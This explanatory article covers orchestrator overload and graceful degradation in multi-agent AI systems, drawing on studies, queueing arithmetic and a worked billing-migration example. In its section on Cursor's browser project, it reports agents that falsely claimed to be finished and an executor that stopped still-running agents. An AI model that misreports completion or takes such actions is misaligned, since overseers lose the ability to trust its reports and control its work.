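# Orchestrator overload and graceful degradation in hierarchical AI agent systems

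## What is an orchestrator, and when is it overloaded?

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task into parts, assigns them to other agents, called subagents, tracks their progress and combines their results. Developers also call it a lead agent or a planner. They build such hierarchies for research, programming and office work that is too large for one agent, or that goes faster when several agents work at once. An agent is overloaded when it receives work or information faster, or in greater volume, than it can handle well. This can happen to any agent, but an orchestrator's overload affects everything its subagents do.

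### Agents, tokens and tool calls

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once. It is limited to a certain number of tokens and has to hold everything relevant to the next step, including the instructions, earlier messages and the results of the model's own actions. By itself, a model only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example to look up an invoice, and ordinary software carries out the request and puts the result into the context window.

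Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). The software developer Willison (2025) praised this definition for its clarity. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) also include memory and communication protocols in the software around the model. They caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that its output resembles what a person would write when planning.

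### The orchestrator's loop

In an invented example, a company is replacing its billing system and has to move 400 customer accounts to the new one. One orchestrator runs the job with 12 subagents. Each account has contact details, a payment method, open invoices and sometimes a credit balance, and the company wants no customer billed twice or forgotten.

The orchestrator starts with a plan. It reads the documentation of both systems, breaks the job into tasks and works out which tasks depend on which. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of university course slides, includes a compact test for this. Let R be the set of things a task reads and W the set of things it writes. Tasks A and B can safely run side by side only if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes:

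W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) = ∅

Two ordinary customer accounts pass this test, but two accounts that draw on the same parent company's credit balance fail it, even if they are listed separately. The coordinator should also launch only tasks that are ready, meaning that every task they depend on is complete. If the new system needs its tax rates before it can accept any account, the first round of the migration has only one ready task and needs one subagent, not 12.

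Once the tax rates are in, the orchestrator spawns (starts) its subagents, each with its own context window. Willison observed in a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that this works much like any other tool call for the orchestrator. The orchestrator then assigns 33 accounts to each of eight subagents and 34 to each of the other four. According to teaching material from UT Austin, a good assignment has four fields: the objective, the output format, the tools and the boundaries. The boundaries include a stopping point, such as 12 minutes.

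The orchestrator then waits or does other work until reports come in. It reads them and looks for conflicts. Suppose two subagents have each moved the same parent company's credit of $5,000. Each report looks correct on its own, so the orchestrator has to read both to see that the customer now has $10,000. It has one of the entries reversed, combines the reports into a single record, and compares the totals with the old system's. Finally, it decides whether to stop. If 391 accounts have moved and nine have not, it can repeat the loop for those nine or stop and pass them to a person.

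### Anthropic's research system of 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published on June 13, 2025, describes a real case of the same loop in the feature that lets Claude research a question across the web. At that time, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. When a question arrived, the lead agent worked out an approach and saved its plan to external memory, because the system cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which could have included the plan. The lead agent then created subagents, each of which searched, evaluated the results and returned its findings. The lead agent combined these findings and decided whether it needed another round. At the end, a separate citation agent matched the claims to their sources.

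On Anthropic's internal research test, this arrangement outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The advantage was largest for questions that split into many independent searches, such as naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both the division of labour and the greater token use, although the separate context windows made that greater use possible. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for tasks in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

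The early versions managed their subagents badly. In passages Willison quotes, the engineers recall lead agents that spawned 50 subagents for simple queries, and agents that distracted each other with excessive updates. The engineers responded mainly by rewriting the prompts. A single slow subagent could also hold up the lead agent. The lead agent started three to five subagents at a time and, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains, had to wait for all of them before moving on. Anthropic wanted to remove this wait but had not fully solved the coordination and error-handling problems that doing so raised.

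Hierarchies have since grown far larger. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The lead had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts, but the agents also claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, so much of the traffic could bypass the lead. By contrast, Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) is a guide to folding subagents back into the main agent. Anthropic's reason, as summarised in its article index, is that fewer subagents can mean better quality, lower cost and less delay.

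### Four kinds of overload

The most familiar kind of overload is too much text in the context window. If each of the 400 accounts produces a 600-token report, the reports total 240,000 tokens, and a 200,000-token window is full after 333 accounts even if the plan and instructions take up no room. Trouble can start well before that point. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) warns that every file the agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in the window, slowing responses and raising costs, and there is separate evidence that judgement worsens too. Subagents partly solve this by reading the long documents and returning only digests, but with enough subagents, the digests together also become too long.

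Too many events per minute can also overload an orchestrator, even when its context window is nearly empty. Suppose each of the 12 subagents sends a progress note every two minutes, and the orchestrator takes 15 seconds to read and answer one. Six notes arrive per minute and need 90 seconds of work, so the queue grows even if the notes are short, and a larger context window doesn't help. The excessive updates in Anthropic's early system were this kind of traffic. Some of it is unavoidable in a strict hierarchy, because anything one subagent learns that matters to another has to go through the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason, and adds that details are often lost in summary after several such relays.

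Overload from having too many roles is harder to measure. In the migration, one agent plans the work, assigns it, tracks it, checks it and settles conflicts, and it may do some of the work too. In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the main agent writes code, edits files and runs commands while its subagents search in the background. Each role needs different information and a different standard of care, and an agent halfway through repairing one account is less likely to notice that two others conflict. The course slides from UT Austin recommend taking some roles away from the model. Ordinary code can track which tasks are ready, manage the budget and enforce the waiting points, leaving the model the parts that need judgement.

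The last kind of overload is too little budget, whether in tokens, money, time or permitted requests. Suppose the company allows 20 million tokens to migrate 400 accounts, or 50,000 per account. If awkward accounts push the average to 80,000, the budget runs out after 250 accounts, and some of the remaining 150 may be half moved. Giving each subagent a separate context window doesn't help with this. In Claude Code, a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation.

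The four kinds of overload make one another worse. A crowded context slows each response, slower responses lengthen the queue of events, and redoing bad work uses up the budget. It still helps to separate them, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, adding subagents keeps long documents out of the orchestrator's window but sends it more messages and uses up the budget faster. A hardware shortage is also easy to mistake for an overloaded orchestrator. In Martin's account, a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents, and the team had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because memory, disk or processor capacity ran out. The remedy was a separate virtual machine for each agent, which would not help a lead agent with too many messages to read.

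### Slope and cliff

How a system responds to overload depends on its design. Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order under stress while the remaining functions stay correct and safe. Useful output rises in step with load until the system reaches capacity. Beyond that point, output levels off or declines slowly in a gracefully degrading system and drops sharply in a brittle one.

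A little arithmetic with the migration shows where the cliff comes from. Suppose the orchestrator needs 1.5 minutes to check a report and confirm the account, so that it can confirm 40 an hour. Twelve subagents that take 18 minutes per account send exactly 40 reports an hour. Now the company switches to faster subagents, and λ reports arrive each hour, with λ above 40. The orchestrator confirms x of them and leaves λ − x waiting. Each waiting report still costs it c minutes of attention. Its hour is full when

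1.5x + c(λ − x) = 60, which gives x = (60 − cλ) / (1.5 − c)

In one design, a waiting report goes into a queue, and filing it takes six seconds (c = 0.1). In the other, subagents that get no answer keep sending reminders, and reading these takes a minute per waiting report (c = 1).

| Reports arriving per hour | Accounts confirmed, with a queue | Accounts confirmed, with reminders |
|---|---|---|
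| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 45 | 39.6 | 30 |
| 50 | 39.3 | 20 |
| 60 | 38.6 | 0 |

When the subagents need 12 minutes per account, they produce 60 reports an hour, and the orchestrator in the second design spends the whole hour on reminders. Both designs have the same model and capacity, and differ only in how much of the orchestrator's time unfinished work takes up. This calculation covers a single hour and ignores any backlog from the hour before. If the surplus persists, even the first design needs a fallback, a simpler way of working for when the normal one fails.

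The definition includes the word "useful" because an orchestrator that stopped checking could approve all 60 reports, and a chart of completed accounts would show no decline. If a third of those accounts had wrong balances, the company would have 40 good accounts, 20 bad ones and no list of which were which, which is worse than having 38 good accounts and a queue.

### Faults, errors and failures

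Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. A fault is a defect or disturbance that can put the system into an incorrect state, and that incorrect state is an error. A failure happens when the service the system delivers departs from what it should be. In the migration, an instruction to "copy the balance" that leaves out whether credits carry a minus sign is a fault. It does no harm until a subagent reaches an account with an $80 credit and records it as an $80 debt, which is an error. The failure happens when the customer, whom the company owes $80, receives a bill for that amount.

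Days may pass between the error and the failure, and checking during that time can prevent the failure. An orchestrator that compares totals will find the $80 error, but one that is behind on its reading may miss it, so overload can turn errors into failures even when it causes no new faults. These terms also apply at each level of the hierarchy. A subagent that returns a wrong report has failed at its own job, and for the orchestrator that report is an external fault.

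### Why the orchestrator's limits matter more

Reid and colleagues describe a few typical multi-agent settings, including a "centralised orchestrator with specialised delegates". The orchestrator receives the main task, gives each delegate a piece of it and exchanges messages with the delegates, which generally cannot see the full task. They argue that the orchestrator's limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it divides the task poorly, picks the wrong specialist or performs worse as the situation grows complicated, all the delegates' work suffers.

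An orchestrator's failure can do more damage than a subagent's. If a subagent breaks down in the migration, 33 or 34 accounts are at risk, and the orchestrator can notice the gap and reassign them. If the orchestrator schedules the old system's shutdown before the new one has taken over, all 400 accounts are at risk. Each subagent's instruction still looks sensible, and no subagent has the information to detect the mistake. If the orchestrator stops working altogether, so does the whole system, as Anthropic notes.

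Reid and colleagues reason from the structure of these systems, not from measured failure rates, and their reasoning has limits. A subagent with access to a shared database can damage all 400 accounts on its own. A hierarchy can also let agents other than the orchestrator see the whole project. The 999 helpers in the Fermat project could read a shared record of tasks and finished work, and a migration could keep a similar record that all 12 subagents can read. A subagent that looked up the parent company there would see that its $5,000 credit had already moved.

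## Why does an orchestrator's judgement get worse as work piles up?

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, built an orchestrator with so many roles that it stopped doing several of them properly. Lin describes the project, a test of whether a large team of agents could write a web browser, in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In an early version, a planner laid out the work, an executor handed tasks to worker agents, and a judge then decided whether to run another round. This was too rigid, because every round lasted as long as its slowest worker and the plan could not easily change when agents ran into new problems. Cursor therefore moved the planning to the executor, dropped the judge and let the executor run continuously.

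The "continuous executor" now had nine roles. It planned, explored the code, did research, spawned tasks, checked on workers, reviewed code, made edits, merged the workers' output and decided when the job was done. Then it began to sleep at random and stop agents that were still running. It did work it should have delegated, and it would not plan or spawn more than a few narrow tasks. It merged changes badly and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. Lin concludes that, with so many roles and objectives at once, "it makes sense it was overwhelmed". In Cursor's next design, the planners did no coding and could create further planners beneath them.

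The diagnosis is plausible, but Cursor made it in hindsight and did not remove the roles one at a time, so nobody knows which of the nine caused the problems. One symptom also appeared before the roles existed. Lin began the project with a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, and it repeatedly announced success long before the browser was ready, even though it had no workers to manage. But a full context window is unlikely to be the whole explanation either. The executor malfunctioned even though Cursor's agents already summarised their history when they reached the context limit and rewrote their notes instead of adding to them.

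### The orchestrator's tax

In another case, the clearer problem was the text in the context. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which four subagents were restructuring part of a program. Three of them, running in parallel, finished within about 12 minutes, compared with about 25 if they had run one after another. But their results arrived out of order, and the session became harder to follow than the code. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, stopped the work and asked the orchestrator to assess its own delegation.

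The trouble came from checking on the agents, which the orchestrator had suggested and Garg had agreed to. The status tool fetched a subagent's entire transcript, which added tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output to the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same. Subagents are supposed to keep this material out of the orchestrator's context.

According to the orchestrator, these checks used more tokens than all the background reading that the four subagents had duplicated. Garg warns that this ranking was the orchestrator's own account and that no token counts for individual calls could confirm it. The transcripts and running times were real, but the claim that the checks used the most tokens is still a guess.

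Garg's more useful point is that a tool call adds its tokens to the session once, but the text stays in the context and can influence every later decision. Suppose each transcript in the billing migration is 30,000 tokens long. Checking each of the 12 subagents once would add 360,000 tokens, more than a 200,000-token window can hold. A single transcript would fit, but over the next 40 steps the model would process it 40 times, or 1.2 million tokens in all, when the orchestrator needed only the count of finished accounts, 19 of 33.

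Garg responded with a few standing rules. The orchestrator should not poll subagents when it can answer the question itself, and it should never fetch a full transcript for a quick status check. It should also prefer two to four subagents at a time and keep tasks that need the same background knowledge together. Garg set these numbers for Claude Sonnet 5 and one kind of work, and does not expect them to hold everywhere. Garg also believes that extra text makes it harder for a model to pick out what matters even when the context window has plenty of room, though the incident provided no way to test this.

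### An equation for indecision

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, tried to describe the decline mathematically. In their setup, an orchestrator chooses at each step which of several specialised agents, called executors, should act next. If pᵢ is the probability that it chooses executor i, its scheduling entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the orchestrator's choice of executor is. An orchestrator certain to choose one executor has an entropy of 0, and one split evenly between two has an entropy of 1. With seven executors, the maximum is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, which occurs when the orchestrator is equally likely to pick any of them.

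Zhu and colleagues propose that the average entropy after t steps follows this curve:

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + β ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes the orchestrator's search for a solution, in which it tries one approach, overshoots, corrects itself and gradually settles. Zhu and colleagues base this on an analogy. Earlier text in the context keeps influencing the next choice, so they treat the orchestrator as an optimisation process with momentum, which in the simplest case moves like a damped spring that friction brings to rest.

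The second term describes the effect of accumulating context. Each step adds an executor's output, which Zhu and colleagues treat as random noise that spreads the probabilities out by diffusion. In diffusion, variance grows in proportion to time, and the entropy of a bell-shaped distribution grows with the logarithm of its variance, so uncertainty rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

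| Symbol | What it sets in the curve | Interpretation by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A | Size of the swings at the start | Complexity of the task |
| γ | How fast the swings die away | Efficiency in settling on a solution |
| ω | How often the swings repeat | Pace of switching between approaches |
| φ | Where in a swing the curve begins | Bias from the wording of the request |
| β | Steepness of the slow rise | Sensitivity to accumulated context |
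| H₀ | Height of the baseline | Randomness in the model itself |

To fit the curve, Zhu and colleagues needed to know what the orchestrator did at every step, but most benchmarks check only the final answer. They therefore generated 679 tasks with intermediate checkpoints by working backwards from known answers. In one task, the system has to recognise a film from its poster, identify the director, look up the director's year of birth and add the film to a playlist. Seven executors running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o did the work, with a limit of 20 steps per task. The researchers tried more than 20 models as the orchestrator and fitted the equation to six of them.

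The table below gives the fitted values, together with the size of the context term after six steps and two measures of success. A step counts as correct if its checkpoint matches, and a task only if all its checkpoints do. (The success rates for Qwen3-Max are the ones listed in the study under Qwen-Max.)

| Orchestrator | A | γ | ω | β | Context term at t = 6, in bits | Steps correct | Tasks correct |
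|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.87 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.87 | 1.69 | 60.8% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.83 | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.42 | 1.52 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.83 | 36.6% | 29.6% |
| Grok 4 | 4.47 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 2.14 | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.65 | 1.92 | 1.73 | 1.12 | 2.18 | 30.2% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.71 | 2.13 | 3.42 | 1.37 | 2.67 | 42.9% | 29.7% |

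After six steps of accumulated context, the context term is β × ln 7, or 1.946β. This is 0.87 × 1.946 = 1.69 bits for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.37 × 1.946 = 2.67 bits for DeepSeek-V3.1. The maximum, 2.81 bits, corresponds to choosing executors at random. If the equation is right, six steps bring DeepSeek-V3.1 close to that maximum, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still some way from it.

Zhu and colleagues also examined failed runs by hand, using GPT-4o as the orchestrator in four kinds of system: research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator, for bad planning or sending work to the wrong agent, and 32.3% to the executors, for errors in using tools (the paper's introduction gives 32.4%). The orchestrator's share was highest in document retrieval, at 79.0%, and was 63.8% in web browsing.

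This gives some measured support to Reid and colleagues' argument that an orchestrator's limits hold back the whole system. The split probably exaggerates the difference, though. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator can often make up for an executor's error, but that doing so gives it more to reason about. Some of the failures attributed to the orchestrator may therefore have started with an executor. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

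### Does the equation hold up?

This equation has six free parameters, and Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first six steps. A curve with six adjustable numbers can pass through or close to almost any six averages, so the close match is weak evidence that the theory behind it is correct. They stopped at six steps because the choice of executor is close to uniform by then. They also refitted the curve to 12 steps, with the orchestrator's memory compressed, and found that entropy and step success were negatively correlated (r = −0.73). That is a fairer test, but anything that tends to rise over the course of a task will correlate negatively with a success rate that falls.

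The amplitudes are a second problem. All six are above 2.81 bits, the maximum entropy for seven executors, yet Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 8.42 as part of the "highest initial entropy". The curve can stay within the limit, because by the first step the damping has reduced GPT-4.1's swing to at most 1.84 bits. But A then describes a moment before the first observation, and it is hard to see why it should measure the complexity of the task. In the pooled data for the first step, one executor received 67.7% of the calls and another 30.0%, which gives an entropy of only about 1.1 bits.

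β has troubles of its own. The derivation from diffusion gives it a fixed value of ½, or 0.72 when entropy is in bits, however fast the noise spreads. All six fitted values are higher. In a further set of tests, β was 0.47 under normal conditions and fell to 0.16 when Zhu and colleagues replaced the executors' outputs with clean evidence, as one would expect. But it also fell, to 0.32, when they deliberately inserted errors. The logarithm has no upper limit either. At the 20th step, DeepSeek-V3.1's context term alone would be 4.17 bits.

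Models with a low β do not reliably get good results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest β and the most correct steps, but it completed about as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, which has the highest β. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 have the same β and very different success rates. The largest drop in the data also came too early for accumulating context to explain it. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 22% at the second step, when there was hardly any history. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to overly broad exploration.

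Finally, entropy measures how evenly an orchestrator spreads its choices, not whether they are good. An orchestrator that sends every invoice to the same wrong specialist has an entropy of zero. In the billing migration, where the 12 subagents are interchangeable, spreading the accounts evenly among them gives the maximum entropy of 3.58 bits and does no harm. The nearly uniform choice at the sixth step also pools the decisions of all the models, so it could come from several models that each firmly prefer a different executor.

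The remaining evidence describes how some 2025 models behaved. Their accuracy generally fell over the first few steps, and their choices became more varied. When the executors made API calls, which return short, structured results, β was only 0.01. Twelve subagents that report in a few fixed fields may therefore impair the orchestrator's judgement less than twelve that write long prose reports, although a single fitted number is weak evidence for this.

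### Length, steps or number of items?

In the equation, t counts steps, so it cannot show whether an orchestrator gets worse because it has taken many steps, because its context is long, or because it has many separate things to track. All three normally grow together. In several 2026 studies that separate them, context length alone mattered less than one might expect.

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models batches of easy items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. They used only items that every model had got right individually. Success declined slightly with 20 to 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and was below 20% for every model at 2,000. Success hardly changed when they added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the items' average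 length. Success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length, but the correlation with length almost disappeared when the number of items was held fixed. The length tests left out the most expensive models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because of their cost.

A migration of 400 accounts is in the range where these models began to fail. The models in the study had to do the counting themselves, so a sensible precaution is to have ordinary code add up the balances. The orchestrator should not be relied on to ask for this, since models suggested working in batches in only 27 of the 171 runs where they left out some of the items.

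Combining many results seems especially difficult for orchestrators. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators and had a language model grade how well they divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Scores for combining were consistently the lowest, and weaker models had the most trouble with it.

Current models can ignore a lot of irrelevant text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, when irrelevant puzzles lengthened its prompt from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens. The transcripts in Garg's session may have been more distracting than unrelated puzzles because they were about the work the orchestrator was managing.

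The number of steps has its own effect because errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability r and depends on the one before, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. At 99% per step, 33 steps succeed 72% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on synthetic tasks, including keeping several account balances correct through a series of operations. The models received the same operations one at a time with the full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in a single prompt. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by half with the shortened history.

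Shortening the context thus made the decline steeper, the opposite of what one would expect if length were the cause. Mittal attributes this to the models losing the record of their earlier work. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and on one task that required tool calls, all of them did badly by the 16th step. This does not set a limit for newer systems, since Cursor's later design ran for a week without help. The formula also applies only to steps that depend on one another. It does not apply across ordinary customers' accounts, because an error in one does not affect the next.

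In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that shortening the context can help. They studied four open models with windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens on long searches. As the searches went on, the models increasingly gave up or settled for a wrong answer that they had described as uncertain in their reasoning, long before the window was full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its searches this way on the BrowseComp test, and prompting it to continue reduced this only to 57.8%. These failures were more common when the context contained more unsuccessful attempts, even among searches of similar length.

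Summarising or deleting old material made the models search for longer and raised their accuracy. Delegating searches to subagents that returned only summaries raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%, the best result of the seven methods. It also helped GLM-4.7, but less than the other six methods did.

The two results are compatible if the effect of shortening a history depends on which text is removed. Mittal's shortened history left out working notes that the models needed, while Xia and colleagues mostly removed search results and failed attempts. The findings of *No Reset* (2026) fit this explanation. It compared agents that carry their context from task to task with agents that start afresh, and found differences even when the window was never close to full. It attributes these differences to how the agents use the accumulated context. An orchestrator has reason to keep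 a list of confirmed accounts but not the transcript of a subagent's 11 failed logins. Keeping part of the window free does not by itself ensure that the list stays and the transcript goes.

### Eighty clinical tasks at once

In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when work arrives all at once rather than piling up over time. They gave AI systems batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 medical tasks of three kinds: finding research abstracts, extracting fields from hospital discharge notes and calculating drug doses. In one design, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had a single tool, and then merged the answers. Four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B) each ran ten batches of every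 size in both designs.

| | Accuracy with 5 tasks | Accuracy with 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, all models | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrator and workers, all models | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Single agent, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 33.9% |
| Orchestrator and workers, GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 91.4% |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the single agent also used 3.9 million tokens for 80 tasks, while the orchestrator and workers used 60,000. The orchestrated design took about three times as long as the single agent for five tasks, but when the batch grew to 80, its running time increased about 14-fold, compared with 111-fold for the single agent.

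Part of the single agent's collapse may have had little to do with judgement, because every batch had to end in a valid answer in a fixed data format, and several large single-agent batches with Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B returned nothing. The tasks were also independent, and the orchestrator only had to choose a tool, pass the task on and collect the answer. It never had to notice a conflict such as two workers moving the same $5,000 credit. The study is therefore better evidence about the executor that Cursor built, which did much of the work itself, than about an orchestrator that has delegated everything and still has too much to decide. Klang and colleagues still show that the lighter role has limits, since pooled accuracy fell by 25 points even with workers.

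An orchestrator also gains more from delegating when its context is tight. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated the execution of orchestration plans under different context limits. At 16,000 tokens, the multi-agent plans scored 0.302 higher in quality than a single agent, but at 128,000 tokens the advantage was only 0.007. At that larger limit, the multi-agent plans were still better mainly on problems with 100 subtasks, where the single agent had to compress its context 240 times on average. On problems with 50 subtasks or fewer, the single agent did better because it didn't lose information by passing it between agents.

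### Should an orchestrator think harder?

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and developers can often set how much. Zhu and colleagues found that more reasoning can make an orchestrator's decisions worse, which they call the "reasoning trap". When they switched GPT-5 from high to low reasoning effort, its share of correct steps rose from 25.1% to 30.2% and its token use fell by about 69%. Qwen3-Max also improved, to 41.3%, when they turned reasoning off. They attribute this to the model's own reasoning competing for attention with the instructions and the executors' reports.

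In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (January 2026), Żywot, Chen and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built an orchestrator with three subagents, for web search, programming and reading files, all running on the small model Qwen3-8B, and turned reasoning on and off at each level. The table shows accuracy on tests of general assistance (GAIA), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME) and questions that combine several documents (MuSiQue).

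| Which agents reason | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 42.4% | 20.0% | 11.0% |
| Subagents only | 15.8% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 14.0% |
| All | 24.8% | 58.6% | 55.0% | 15.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the orchestrator's reasoning, which also cut the average number of turns from 3.6 to 2.0. In one case, an orchestrator without reasoning called a nonexistent video tool 15 times in a row. With reasoning, it detected that the tool was missing and found the answer with one web search.

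The largest gain was in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about orchestration. With reasoning on, the orchestrator solved those problems itself and made no tool calls. The improvement on GAIA is more relevant because its tasks need tools.

Differences in memory may reconcile the two studies. At each turn, the orchestrator in the small-agents study received the question, its plan and a short record of completed steps instead of its whole history, so there was less for its reasoning to crowd out. When Żywot and colleagues removed this structured memory, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME but rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on MuSiQue. The two studies differ less than this suggests, though, because the prompts that Zhu and colleagues publish also tell the orchestrator to compress each result into a short summary for a shared task board.

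Those prompts suggest another explanation, because they instruct the orchestrator to accept intermediate results as true and not to add verification tasks unless there is a clear sign of error. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which tested eight models, found that agents often check their own work more at higher effort, sometimes redundantly. Higher effort often raised overall success, but agents could also fail tasks they had solved at lower effort. A model that checks everything would do badly in a system whose instructions discourage checking and whose tasks end after 20 steps.

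The studies also tested different amounts of reasoning. Żywot and colleagues compared none with some, whereas GPT-5's reasoning ranged from a little to a lot, and the best amount may be in between. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested how well models write the instructions for a team of agents. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of the scenarios at medium reasoning effort and 53.3% at both low and high. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 0% at low, 16.7% at medium and 6.7% at high. But there were only 30 scenarios, so GPT-5.5 passed just three more at medium effort than at low or high. A middle optimum also doesn't explain why Qwen3-Max did best with no reasoning.

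*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives the most convincing account. It examined agents that answer questions about data, some of which tended to answer without looking at the data first. GPT-5.4 did this with reasoning turned off, and turning it on fixed the problem and helped more than adding an orchestrator. GPT-5.5 did it at every level of effort, and only an orchestrated design that required outside evidence got it to check the data. In Żywot and colleagues' system, the orchestrator guessed too early without reasoning, and with reasoning it sometimes deduced an answer that it should have looked up. More reasoning can help the migration's orchestrator work out that two accounts share a credit balance, but it has to query the new billing system to learn whether the credit has already moved.

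## How many subagents can one orchestrator manage?

An orchestrator's span of control is the number of subagents it directly manages. There is no single maximum, because an orchestrator can run out of time to read reports, room to hold them, or attention to check them, and each limit allows a different number of subagents. The time limit is the easiest to calculate.

### The reporting queue

Suppose each subagent in the billing migration sends a report every five minutes on average, and the orchestrator takes an average of 20 seconds to handle one. Twelve subagents send 2.4 reports a minute, and the orchestrator can handle three. It has a fifth of its time to spare, but some reports still have to wait, because three may arrive in the same half-minute and a report about a conflict takes longer to handle than one about a routine account.

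The standard model for this, the M/M/1 queue, assumes that reports arrive at random and independently of one another. It also assumes that handling times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If λ reports arrive per minute and the orchestrator can handle μ per minute, the mean time from a report's arrival to the end of its handling is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

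With 12 subagents, the mean time is 1 / (3 − 2.4) = 1.67 minutes, or 100 seconds. Two more subagents raise λ to 2.8 and triple the mean time to 300 seconds. With 15, reports arrive as fast as the orchestrator can handle them, and the queue grows without limit.

The delays depend on the assumptions. If every report took exactly 20 seconds, the mean time would be 60 seconds with 12 subagents and 160 with 14. If subagents that started together also reported together, the waits would be longer. The limit of 15 depends only on the averages, since it is the reporting interval divided by the handling time (300 / 20). Anything that slows the orchestrator lowers the limit. If a crowded context raises the handling time to 25 seconds, the limit falls to 12, and the existing team is already too large.

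So far we have assumed that each subagent keeps working after it sends a report. If subagents instead wait for a reply before continuing, new reports arrive more slowly as the queue grows, because each subagent in the queue cannot send another. Twelve such subagents can never have more than 12 reports outstanding. The table compares the two arrangements under the same timing assumptions.

| Subagents | Mean time to clear a report if subagents carry on | Mean time if subagents wait for a reply |
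|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 12 | 100 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 14 | 300 seconds | 59 seconds |
| 15 | Grows without limit | 66 seconds |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 119 seconds |
| 30 | Grows without limit | 300 seconds |

The drawback is that with 30 subagents, each spends about as long waiting as working. The orchestrator still handles only three reports a minute, which 15 subagents could supply if they never had to wait, so the other 15 add cost but no output. The queue also stops limiting itself if waiting subagents send reminders or carry on without an answer.

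Developers often set a limit by hand. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an example extension for one of them, Pi, that runs four subagents at a time and accepts at most eight tasks. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system that creates at most 16 subagents per question, including reviewers. Garg's rule for Claude Code was two to four subagents. These limits are design choices and don't show where performance would have broken down.

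### Five designs, 260 configurations

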